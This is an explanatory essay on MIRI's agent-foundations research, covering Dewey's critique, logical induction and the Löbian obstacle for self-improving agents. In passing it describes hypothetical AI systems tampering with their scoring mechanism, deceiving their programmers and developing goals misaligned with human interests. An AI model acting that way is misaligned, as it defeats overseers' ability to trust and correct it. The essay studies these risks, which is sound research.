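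where $s'$ ranges over the positions that one legal move can produce. A machine that works backwards from finished games can find the value of every position, and so the best move. No real computer can do this, because the tree of possible games is far too large. Practical programs look some way ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. With the equation, though, a programmer knows what the estimates are estimates of and can ask why a certain shortcut should give good ones. More than forty years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

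MIRI also used probability theory to show how a theory can reveal a flaw that no test has found. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing evidence $E$ is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If a system starts with $P(H)=0$, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at 0 whatever the evidence. A programmer who knows the rule can see from the design alone that the system will never learn that $H$ is true. MIRI thought that neural-network researchers could have come quite far without probability theory, but would have found it harder to make their systems reliable. It suspected that AI theory was still missing similarly large pieces.

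MIRI cited as precedents Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who formulated axioms for probability. MIRI didn't count failed attempts to formalize a subject, so its list doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Kolmogorov is also an odd example of theory coming first, because insurers and physicists had used probability for generations before he published his axioms in 1933. The chess example may be misleading in another way. The rules of chess define winning exactly, so practical programs can approximate an ideal player, but nobody knows whether general intelligence has such an ideal.

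### Problems that a bigger computer wouldn't solve

MIRI looked for research topics by asking what people still couldn't do if the challenge were much simpler. In its main example, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The computer may use any method and take apart anything to get the carbon.

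If the task came with a score, unlimited computing power would be enough. The computer could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about its surroundings, throw out those that contradict what it has observed, and choose the plan

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,R(q,a)$$

where $Q$ is the set of remaining programs, $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits (so that simpler hypotheses count for more) and $R(q,a)$ is the score that $q$ predicts for plan $a$. This is a simplified version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. It would work for answering questions about pictures or conversations, as long as the computer couldn't tamper with whatever did the scoring. If it could, the plan with the highest predicted score would probably be to break in and change the score.

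The computer gets no score for making diamond, so it would have to count the carbon atoms in each hypothesis. But the hypotheses are arbitrary programs in which nothing is labeled as an atom. Even if the computer found the atoms, its model might change. It might start out treating atoms as basic and later learn about protons, neutrons and electrons, and it would still have to make diamond. MIRI said that nobody knew how to write this program, even with unlimited computing power.

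The 2014 agenda concentrated on problems like this one and left those that brute force could solve in principle to the rest of the field. It included deep learning in the work it left to others, as a powerful way to solve such problems in practice.

### How the selection criteria favored theory

Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that met four criteria:

- Tractable: researchers can state the problem concretely and make progress on it immediately.
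- Uncrowded: few people are working on it, and normal AI research may not solve it. They left out program verification (proving that software meets its specification), which they considered crucial, because an active community was already studying it.
- Focused: a solution helps people build aligned systems in particular, and not just intelligent ones.
- Unsafe to delegate: people can't leave it to an AI. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor. But programmers can't rely on a system that has reasons to deceive them to work out how to prevent deception.

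Delegating work to an AI also requires knowing what to ask for. Someone who understands probability theory can ask an AI for faster approximations to it. Without the theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence in a belief, and might not recognize a bad answer.

Together the criteria excluded most machine-learning work. Nobody had a design for a smarter-than-human system in 2014, so most work that needed one was intractable. Machine learning already had plenty of researchers, most improvements to it made systems more capable without making them better aligned, and future AI could take over much of the engineering. MIRI's 2015 post defined a tractable problem more narrowly, as one that allows productive *mathematical* research today.

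Only the criterion about delegation concerns how important a problem is. The others identify where a small group could contribute at a given time, so which problems meet them can change. A topic becomes crowded once others take it up, and experiments become tractable once there are systems worth experimenting on. By 2016, Taylor and colleagues were starting from learning systems instead.

Soares and Fallenstein admitted that their topics fit the criterion of focus least well. They wrote that decision theory and logical uncertainty could seem like general AI theory, and that people might expect an alignment agenda to concentrate more on constraining AI or teaching it values. They accepted that progress on these topics might make intelligent systems of any kind easier to build, but thought it would make aligned ones "markedly easier" to design. Without that progress, people would have to judge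 practical systems by intuition.

Even if general progress helps everyone, it may help the wrong people more. Such research could shorten the time left for alignment, or advance AI capabilities more than safety. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, report that the researcher Wei Dai made this objection several times and gave it as a reason for ending his own work on decision theory.

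### Dewey's doubts and the replies

Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a detailed criticism of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He agreed with much of MIRI's case. He found AIXI and other existing accounts of ideal reasoning unsatisfactory for most of the reasons MIRI gave. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident in it, but he doubted that MIRI's research would provide one.

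Dewey's main reason was the lack of a precedent. He understood the goal as a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning, chosen because the axioms or their consequences are desirable in themselves. He had found no case in which such axioms had helped anyone design a real AI system or predict, explain or fix a problem in one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction (the prediction method AIXI builds on) came closest to what MIRI wanted, but he observed, in a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, that neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. A neural network that predicts its next input might be describable as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but Dewey doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network works or might fail.

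He also took AI researchers' lack of interest as evidence. Open Philanthropy had asked outside computer scientists to review five of MIRI's papers in this area. Their reviews were mostly unfavorable, although some found individual results novel and impressive. The field had shown much more interest in value specification and corrigibility, so hostility to MIRI didn't explain the reaction well. Dewey saw a weakness in this inference, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered a significant step forward for philosophy.

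Finally, Dewey thought another approach was more promising. Drawing on the writing of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, he suggested that developers could train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. To do serious harm, the system would then have to reach a harmful decision through a series of steps that people endorse. It wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgment, since even a vague one is enough to know that people don't want to be killed. If ignorance of the fundamentals did leave many dangers unforeseen, Dewey expected some to cause informative failures in weaker systems first, though he accepted that others would appear only in very capable ones.

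He gave a mature version of MIRI's research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if there was little other alignment work, and about a 10% chance once he took the other work into account. He still wanted some of MIRI's research to continue, partly because few others were likely to do it.

Soares, who was MIRI's executive director, replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field was already using, and so added little for people who knew them. He considered Bayesian statistics and Judea Pearl's work on causation better examples of useful theory. Soares also compared early design mistakes to a choice made in the early 1970s for the C programming language, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice seemed minor, but decades later it was still a major source of security flaws. However,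 he did not expect most flaws in an AI to cause a catastrophe. He thought a careful team was more likely to get stuck, either because it could not build advanced AI or because it could see that its system was misaligned but did not know how to fix it.

In another part of the reply, which Rice and Manheim reproduce, Soares said he didn't expect each research problem to prevent one particular kind of failure. For instance, he thought a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning would improve people's general understanding of the first advanced systems, which would help with deception, unstable goals and other problems.

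The work of Bayes and Pearl shows that theory can be useful in practice, but Dewey had only denied that complete axiomatic descriptions had been useful. If MIRI was seeking partial insights instead, his objection is much weaker, but it is then harder to explain why decision theory and logical uncertainty are the best places to look for them.

### Taylor's account of the motivation

Jessica Taylor had made a more specific argument earlier that year. MIRI linked to it in its February 2017 newsletter as a statement of the key motivations for its work on highly reliable agent design.

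Taylor began by asking where in a system the reasoning happens. In her terms, top-level reasoning is the reasoning that designers understand at the level of the algorithm. It may produce subsystem reasoning, which they don't understand. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the tree search and the training procedure are top-level, while whatever the trained network does to pick out promising moves is subsystem reasoning.

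She then considered what she called good consequentialist reasoning, the general ability to choose actions by predicting their consequences. People have this ability, and she thought current AI systems did not. She expected the first AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future to have it. If AI development went on as usual, researchers wouldn't know how to write such reasoning into the top level, and it would arise in subsystems. Those subsystems would have effectively random goals that didn't match human interests, and the result would be catastrophic.

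MIRI proposed looking for a simple core of good reasoning and building AI around it. Taylor listed three alternatives. People could do this kind of reasoning themselves and use limited AI systems as tools. They could hope that the parts they understood would continue to account for most of a system's performance, as she thought they did in AlphaGo. Or they could learn to align a "messy" system whose best reasoning happened in a subsystem, as Christiano's program aimed to do. She acknowledged that nobody had yet made a clean argument for studying the core through topics such as decision theory, and that the choice rested mostly on intuitions.

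In the discussion of her argument, Soares clarified that he thought designers could build a highly capable system without understanding good reasoning. This worried him because he thought such a system would be much harder to align. He would have been less worried if he had thought designers needed to understand good reasoning first.

Taylor's argument fits trained systems better than the oscillator does, because she explains where an unwanted goal could come from. But her claim about random goals is too strong as stated. Training selects for behavior that scores well, so what a network learns to pursue is related to the score, even if it isn't what the designers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argued that anything like current techniques would give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead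 to high reward during training. Both arguments assume that the system will have goals about the world at all, an assumption that also came up with coherence.

### Four ways the research might help

Much of the disagreement with Dewey was about what the research was supposed to deliver. Rice and Manheim distinguish four answers, which people had often confused:

- Incidental utility: the research improves people's understanding of some safety problems. Wei Dai argued that decision theory could do this for failures that come from flawed decision procedures.
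- Deconfusion: people are so confused about agency and reasoning that they have no hope of aligning advanced AI until this changes. Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI made arguments of this kind.
- Precise specification: the research will lead to a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. Abram Demski of MIRI expected this to become possible, without necessarily claiming to work toward it.
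- Prediction: the research will lead to a theory that can take any AI system and predict roughly what it will do. John Wentworth said that he was working toward this, but Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for it.

For precise specification, MIRI would need a theory that lets people understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how at least one advanced AI system will act. For prediction, the theory has to let them do this for every advanced AI system that anyone might build.

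Incidental utility is the easiest argument to defend, but it gives no reason to prefer this research to any other. The other three arguments do give reasons to prioritize this research, and the success of machine learning affects them differently. It weakens the argument from precise specification the most. Even if MIRI had shown how to build one advanced system that people understood, companies would still have had to choose it over the neural networks they already knew how to train, and they probably wouldn't have if it cost more or did less.

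The prediction case doesn't have this problem, because a theory that predicted the behavior of every system would apply to neural networks too. It is also by far the most ambitious case. Wentworth compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to quantum mechanics but in practice lets physicists predict things they couldn't otherwise calculate. Rohin Shah doubted that MIRI would find a theory precise enough to support further layers of theory and engineering, as theories in physics do. He expected its theories to remain more like useful analogies, too many steps away from a working AI to help align it. Christiano likewise suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy.

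The argument for deconfusion doesn't depend on finding final equations, so these objections weaken it least. Yudkowsky compared working without deconfusion to planning a flight to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. But the argument is hard to test, because nobody has specified how much confusion is too much. It also doesn't favor MIRI's topics. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that work on machine-learning safety clears up confusion too. And it doesn't favor mathematics over experiments. *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) still presented becoming less confused as the way to approach alignment, but invited people who wanted to pursue it with software and experimentation.

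Rice and Manheim also wrote the case for priority as a logical formula, which requires that AI safety matters, that research on machine-learning safety is unlikely to succeed, and that one of the arguments from deconfusion, precise specification or prediction works. Whichever argument one accepts, even an excellent theory of agency would lose its claim to priority if researchers could align neural networks directly. Soares and Fallenstein's four premises do not rule this out unless one assumes that testing and formal theory are the only ways to gain confidence in a system.

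### What the success of machine learning changed

Developers have since trained neural networks that write software and answer questions on almost any subject, without the theory MIRI was looking for. This is consistent with the 2014 agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein wrote that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence, and that people would then probably be unable to align them. MIRI's 2015 post counted language among the problems that brute force could solve, so progress in language isn't a counterexample to it.

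The worry that ordinary research wouldn't supply the theory in time also proved correct. But MIRI didn't supply it in time either, and Yudkowsky later said that timelines were too short for agent foundations to have a significant impact. The premises establish at most that people need a theory, not that anyone can find one quickly enough.

The reasons for starting with the abstract problem have weakened the most. Soares and Fallenstein thought that without working designs, it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work of aligning real systems. Researchers now have highly capable systems to study, and they have tools to examine and change the systems' internals as well as test their behavior. These transparency tools, which MIRI mentioned in 2015 as work in progress, offer a partial source of confidence besides testing and idealized theory. Tractability is now a reason to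 pursue machine-learning work rather than an objection to it.

The premise about testing has held up best. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that a model can do well on its training objective and yet act unsafely in a different setting. This may happen because the inputs change, an adversary chooses the worst possible prompt, the reward is wrong or human oversight fails. The institute also turns to theory, but its theory is about training. It wants to understand how the course of training and a learning method's inductive biases (its tendencies to settle on some solutions over others) determine what a model does in new situations, and to use that knowledge to develop means of control. So one can accept that tests aren't enough and that we need theory without accepting that the theory should be about ideal agents.

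The essay *Agent foundations* defends the older approach against people who ask what experiments its researchers plan to do. It argues that agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so researchers can study it without interacting directly with the physical world. It also concedes that they don't yet know which mathematical objects to study. This concession is serious because a theorem about ideal agents helps align a neural network only if the network resembles those agents in the relevant ways, and finding that out requires studying the network.

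## Logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors

Real agents have limited time to think. Standard probability theory instead describes an ideal reasoner that already knows everything that follows from what it knows, which no person, neural network or other physical system does. Logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection are two topics in highly reliable agent design that deal with this difference. Vingean reflection covers the case where the reasoner has to judge a smarter agent.

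### A known machine with an unknown output

Soares and Fallenstein used the example of a box with one input chute and two output chutes. Inside, a complicated Rube Goldberg machine takes a ball from the input chute and drops it into one of the output chutes. A reasoner may be unsure where the ball will come out because it doesn't know which machine the box contains. Probability theory handles this well. But a reasoner may also be unsure because, although it knows exactly how the machine works, it hasn't had time to trace the ball's path. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis it considers.

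The assumption comes from a basic law of probability: if $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, arithmetic alone proves it, so 1+1=2 implies it, and a reasoner must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1+1=2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must be just as sure that it is false. A reasoner who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10%, but the law doesn't allow this.

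Bayes' rule doesn't help, because it covers only how to update on new observations. A reasoner can work out the digit by thinking, without the kind of observation it needs to learn how a coin landed.

Almost all practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty. An agent that predicts the effects of a plan or a piece of software usually lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in MIRI's *New report* (2015) that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty existed yet.

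### Logical coherence

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman worked out what it takes for probabilities to respect logic completely. Let $T$ be a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Probabilities for sentences are logically coherent if they meet three conditions for all sentences $\phi$ and $\psi$:

- If $T$ proves $\phi$, then $P(\phi)=1$.
- If $T$ disproves $\phi$, then $P(\phi)=0$.
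- If $T$ proves that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are not both true, then $P(\phi \text{ or } \psi)=P(\phi)+P(\psi)$.

This amounts to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways to settle every question $T$ leaves open. The condition applies only to beliefs and does not involve preferences.

No computer program can calculate coherent probabilities. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses it to find the probability of the sentence "the second program outputs 1", then outputs 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. (There are standard methods for writing programs that refer to their own code.) The second program always finishes, so $T$ can prove what it outputs by following the computation step by step. If it outputs 1, the sentence is a theorem and should have had probability 1, but the first program gave it one half or less. If it outputs 0, the sentence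 should have had probability 0, but the first program gave it more than one half.

A limited reasoner can still approach coherence. Soares and Fallenstein described one that treats any assignment of truth values as possible if it looks consistent so far, and discards it after finding a contradiction. In the box example, the reasoner treats both chutes as possible exits until it has traced the ball's path far enough to rule one out.

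It also needs to decide how likely each possibility is in the meantime. Researchers had suggested many properties for a good method, but some conflict. For instance, it seems that a reasoner should become certain of a general claim if it sees more and more confirmed examples and, in the end, all of them. No computable method can do this and also become coherent in the limit. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed probabilities with many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate them.

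### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* came out two months after the 2016 agenda, and two of its five authors, Taylor and Critch, had also worked on that agenda. The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to have only two of them, that a program can carry it out and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and then proved that ten more follow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes the reasoner's aim as predicting what a theory will prove or disprove well before a routine search finds the proof.

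The method uses an imaginary market with four parts:

1. Proofs: a slow process publishes a growing list of proven sentences. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.
2. Prices: each day the reasoner sets a price between \$0 and \$1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.
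3. Traders: a trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares, based on the prices so far. The time it takes on day $n$ can grow only as fast as some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$. The reasoner has to accept its orders at the posted prices.
4. Plausible worlds: a world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it fits everything on that day's list of proofs and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly.

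Let $x_i(\phi)$ be the number of shares of $\phi$ that a trader buys on day $i$, with a negative number for a sale. In a plausible world $W$, its net worth on day $n$ is

$$\sum_{i \le n}\sum_{\phi} x_i(\phi)\,\bigl(W(\phi)-P_i(\phi)\bigr)$$

where $P_i(\phi)$ is the price on day $i$, and $W(\phi)$ is 1 if $\phi$ is true in $W$ and 0 if it is false. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

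Suppose the reasoner prices 1+1=2 at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than \$5 at risk and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theory proves that at least one of $\phi$ and $\psi$ is true, but doesn't prove either by itself. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, paying \$5 in all. Once a proof appears that at least one of them is true, the shares are together worth at least \$10 in every plausible world.

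The criterion is a weaker form of the rule against Dutch books. That rule forbids any guaranteed loss, which is too strict for a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient. Anyone who has computed the 87,653rd digit of π can take money from someone who gives each possible digit a 10% chance. Garrabrant and colleagues relaxed the rule by considering only trading strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time and by allowing limited losses. A logical inductor may lose to a trader for a million days, as long as the trader can't make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount.

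### How a program can set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this criterion for any theory whose theorems a program can list. Their proof requires traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, because some sentences are about the market itself. One such sentence is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents, so it is worth buying at any price below 50 cents and worthless at any other price. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. If the trader changes its order gradually, there is a price between buying and selling at which it doesn't trade, and that price is stable.

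The construction starts with a single trader. An adjustment raises the price of everything the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of everything it wants to sell, keeping every price between \$0 and \$1. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so do the adjusted prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost \$1 and sells only shares that already cost \$0, so it can't gain from the day's trades. The program searches for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, which limits its total gain over all days to \$1.

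The program handles every trader at once by combining them into a single large trader, adding more each day. It gives each one a budget and a weight, chosen so that their combined losses can't exceed a fixed amount. If one of them could exploit the market, then with a large enough budget it would never run out of money, and its unlimited gains would eventually outweigh the others' limited losses. The combined trader would then make unlimited gains. But the program sets prices that allow the combined trader to gain at most \$1, so no trader can exploit the market.

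### A distant digit of π

The $n$th digit of π is too easy for this market, because a program can compute it in time polynomial in $n$, so some traders would know it on day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore chose positions using the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual version, $\text{Ack}(n,n)$ is 3, 7 and 61 for $n = 1$, 2 and 3, and $2^{2^{2^{65536}}}-3$ for $n = 4$.

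Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that the digit at position $\text{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7. A program can write the claim down quickly, so traders can bet on it on day $n$, long before the list of proofs settles it. Suppose one digit in ten is a 7, but the market keeps pricing these claims at 15 cents. A trader that sells 100 shares takes in \$15 and eventually owes about \$10. If it keeps its bets small and waits for earlier ones to settle before placing more, it can repeat this forever while risking only a fixed amount. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. A logical inductor's prices for $\phi_n$ on day $n$ therefore approach 10 cents.

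This conclusion depends on the unproven assumption that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a series of these positions in π where the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. If such a rule existed, a trader could exploit it, and the prices would have to adjust. Once the list of proofs reaches a particular digit, the price of the claim that it is a 7 goes to \$0 or \$1.

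### What a logical inductor learns

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could gain at least 20 cents per cycle by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are also logically coherent. If $T$ proved $\phi$ but the price of $\phi$ settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then buy a share every day at a profit of 10 cents. Similar trades rule out violations of Gaifman's other two conditions.

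A much simpler program can also give every theorem probability 1 eventually. It gives every sentence probability 0, searches for proofs, and changes the probability to 1 whenever it finds one. A logical inductor is more useful because it gets many sentences right long before it sees their proofs. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ be any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are. Then

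$$P_n(\phi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Running it on input $n$ might take until long after day $n$. A logical inductor still learns the pattern, and for every large enough $n$ it is nearly sure by day $n$ that the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

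A logical inductor can learn to assign high probability to each output being 0, 1 or 2 without becoming certain that this holds for every input. Such certainty would be desirable, but Garrabrant and colleagues had to give it up.

The guarantees about calibration are weaker. A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it considers 80% likely turn out to be true. Consider groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where the sentences in each group are all true if that group's unpredictable digit is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence 50%. But each new group is so much larger than all the earlier ones together that the overall share of true sentences keeps swinging up and down. A logical inductor is well calibrated if the share of true sentences settles down. If it doesn't, the share is only guaranteed to come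 close to the inductor's probabilities again and again, and may move away in between.

Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs. If $f(n)$ is a day later than $n$, then roughly

$$P_n\bigl(\phi_n \mid P_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from an error that disappears as $n$ grows". If the inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence more than 80%, it gives the sentence at least about 80% now. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "more than $p$" with one that takes effect gradually, which avoids paradoxes like that of the sentence about its own price. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences, one for each day, simply approach 50 cents.

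### The limits of logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It has to search for suitable prices each day while taking account of more and more traders, so it needs far more computing power than any single trader. A version that admitted only faster traders could run faster, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns.

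Most of the guarantees also concern what happens eventually. The theorem about timely learning shows that errors become small after some day $N$ but sets no limit on how late that day may be, so a logical inductor could hold absurd beliefs for longer than anyone would ever run it.

Logical induction is also not a method for making decisions. An agent with a deadline has to choose which calculations are worth its time, and a logical inductor doesn't make that choice.

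Logical induction is a good answer to the 2014 agenda's question of how a program could assign rough probabilities to sentences and then refine them. But Dewey's objection applies, because logical induction has no clear use in building a system or finding its faults. That so many properties follow from one condition is evidence that the criterion captures something about good reasoning, but not that a neural network reasons this way.

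### Why a parent can't check every move

Soares and Fallenstein thought that people might create superintelligence indirectly, by building a generally intelligent system that then creates a superintelligent one or becomes one by rewriting itself. The result would then depend on how well the earlier system reasoned about the later one. In MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Vingean reflection, they presented this reasoning as one part of making sure that such a process ends well for people.

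They compared a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Programmers might use existing program verification methods to show that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general has to come up with strategies nobody has thought of, so verifying its behavior is a different kind of problem.

A parent has to check a smarter successor using general facts about how it chooses, much as people can expect a chess program to beat them without knowing which moves it will make. The parent can't work out what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle.

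MIRI studied reasoning about smarter successors mostly with formal logic, although real agents have to reason with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein argued that people often use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as with autopilot software. A careful AI might do the same before making a risky change to itself.

### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests something better. Each suggestion must come with a proof, in some theory $T$, that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent follows the suggestion if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the default action. Anyone who believes that $T$ proves only true statements can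 see that this agent does at least as well as its default.

Now suppose the component suggests replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, but with a cleverer component. The agent can't know in advance what the new component will suggest. It knows only that the successor will follow suggestions that come with a proof in the successor's own theory, $T'$. To approve the change, it needs to establish that these proofs can be relied on, which means that for each relevant statement $\phi$,

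$$T \vdash \Box_{T'}\phi \to \phi$$

Here $T \vdash$ means "$T$ proves that", and $\Box_{T'}\phi$ means "$T'$ proves $\phi$". A natural choice is for the successor to keep the same theory, $T'=T$. The agent could then reason that its own proofs are sound, so the successor's must be too, because both use the same logic.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It applies to any theory $T$ that has a computable list of axioms and includes enough arithmetic:

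$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box_T\phi \to \phi, \text{ then } T \vdash \phi$$

A theory can prove that its proof of a statement would be reliable only if it already proves the statement. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box_T\phi \to \phi$, meaning that $\phi$ is true if $T$ proves it, and add "$\phi$ is false" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that $T$ does not prove $\phi$. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "$\phi$ is false" to $T$ causes a contradiction only if $T$ proves $\phi$. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must therefore be inconsistent, so $T$ proves $\phi$.

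For the agent, $\phi$ is the statement that a certain action is at least as good as the successor's default. If $T$ could prove that any such statement it proves is true, it would prove the statement for every action, however harmful, which would imply that no action is worse than the default. If $T$ is an ordinary theory that mathematicians trust, it can't prove this about itself, so the agent can't use this argument to approve even an obviously safe change to itself, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

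Giving the agent more trust in itself causes another problem, which Fallenstein and Soares called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that waiting again is fine because the button will still get pressed. The goal seems safe either way, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. An agent that can't trust its successor's proofs can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. A good solution has to let an agent approve safe changes without letting it put off its task forever.

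### Tiling agents and partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced the obstacle in a paper announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). A tiling agent will approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. MIRI worked on the idea at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, with help from Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz.

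One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and build $T_2$, $T_3$ and so on in the same way. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, because $T_7$ includes the assumption that $T_6$ is reliable. But the seventh successor uses $T_0$ and can't approve another. Each successor also has to judge the next one with weaker mathematics than its parent used, even though it may be smarter than its parent. Fallenstein and Soares did not find this solution very satisfactory.

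Another solution lets the changes continue forever. Fallenstein had constructed an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, where each theory proves that certain statements are true if the next theory proves them. These statements must have the form "for every number $\ell$, a certain property holds", where a program can check the property for any particular $\ell$. In a world that a program can simulate, "the AI does not destroy the world in the first $\ell$ steps" is such a property. "The button will get pressed eventually" doesn't have this form, because no fixed number of steps can disprove it. Agents therefore can't use this kind of trust to justify procrastination in the same way.

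Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to expected utility by giving later rewards less weight. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight of the reward at step $t$, let $u_t(a)$ be the expected reward at that step after action $a$, and let $d$ be the default. All rewards are between 0 and 1, and the weights have a finite sum. Action $a$ is at least as good as the default exactly if, for all numbers $m$ and $k$,

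$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t u_t(a) + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{k}\gamma_t u_t(d)$$

The left side adds the expected rewards up to step $m$ to the most reward that could come afterwards. The right side counts the default's rewards only up to step $k$. If a program can compute the weights, their sum and the expected rewards, it can check the inequality for any particular $m$ and $k$, which gives the comparison the form the method requires. An agent can use this to approve an endless series of successors, but only if it has an exact mathematical description of the expected utility of every action.

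### Whether the obstacle matters outside formal logic

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't by itself remove the problem. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, and a real agent has limited time and memory, but Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. ("Robust cooperation" refers to programs that cooperate after proving things about each other's code, a topic in decision theory.)

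Christiano and colleagues designed a system that used probabilities instead of proofs to get around the Löbian obstacle, but it ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Logical inductors do better because they learn to trust their future beliefs without the usual paradoxes. But an agent considering a successor has to judge how the successor will act, not only whether its beliefs will be accurate, and a logical inductor doesn't make decisions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page includes a post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

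An AI system could also avoid the obstacle by keeping the same learning method and the same way of choosing actions while its knowledge grew. Such a system might become very capable without ever having to trust a differently designed successor. The problem would return if it began to redesign itself. Proofs would probably not help much if the successor were a large neural network, because nobody knows how to state precisely that such a network will act well, let alone prove it. The Vingean principle still holds for neural networks, however.

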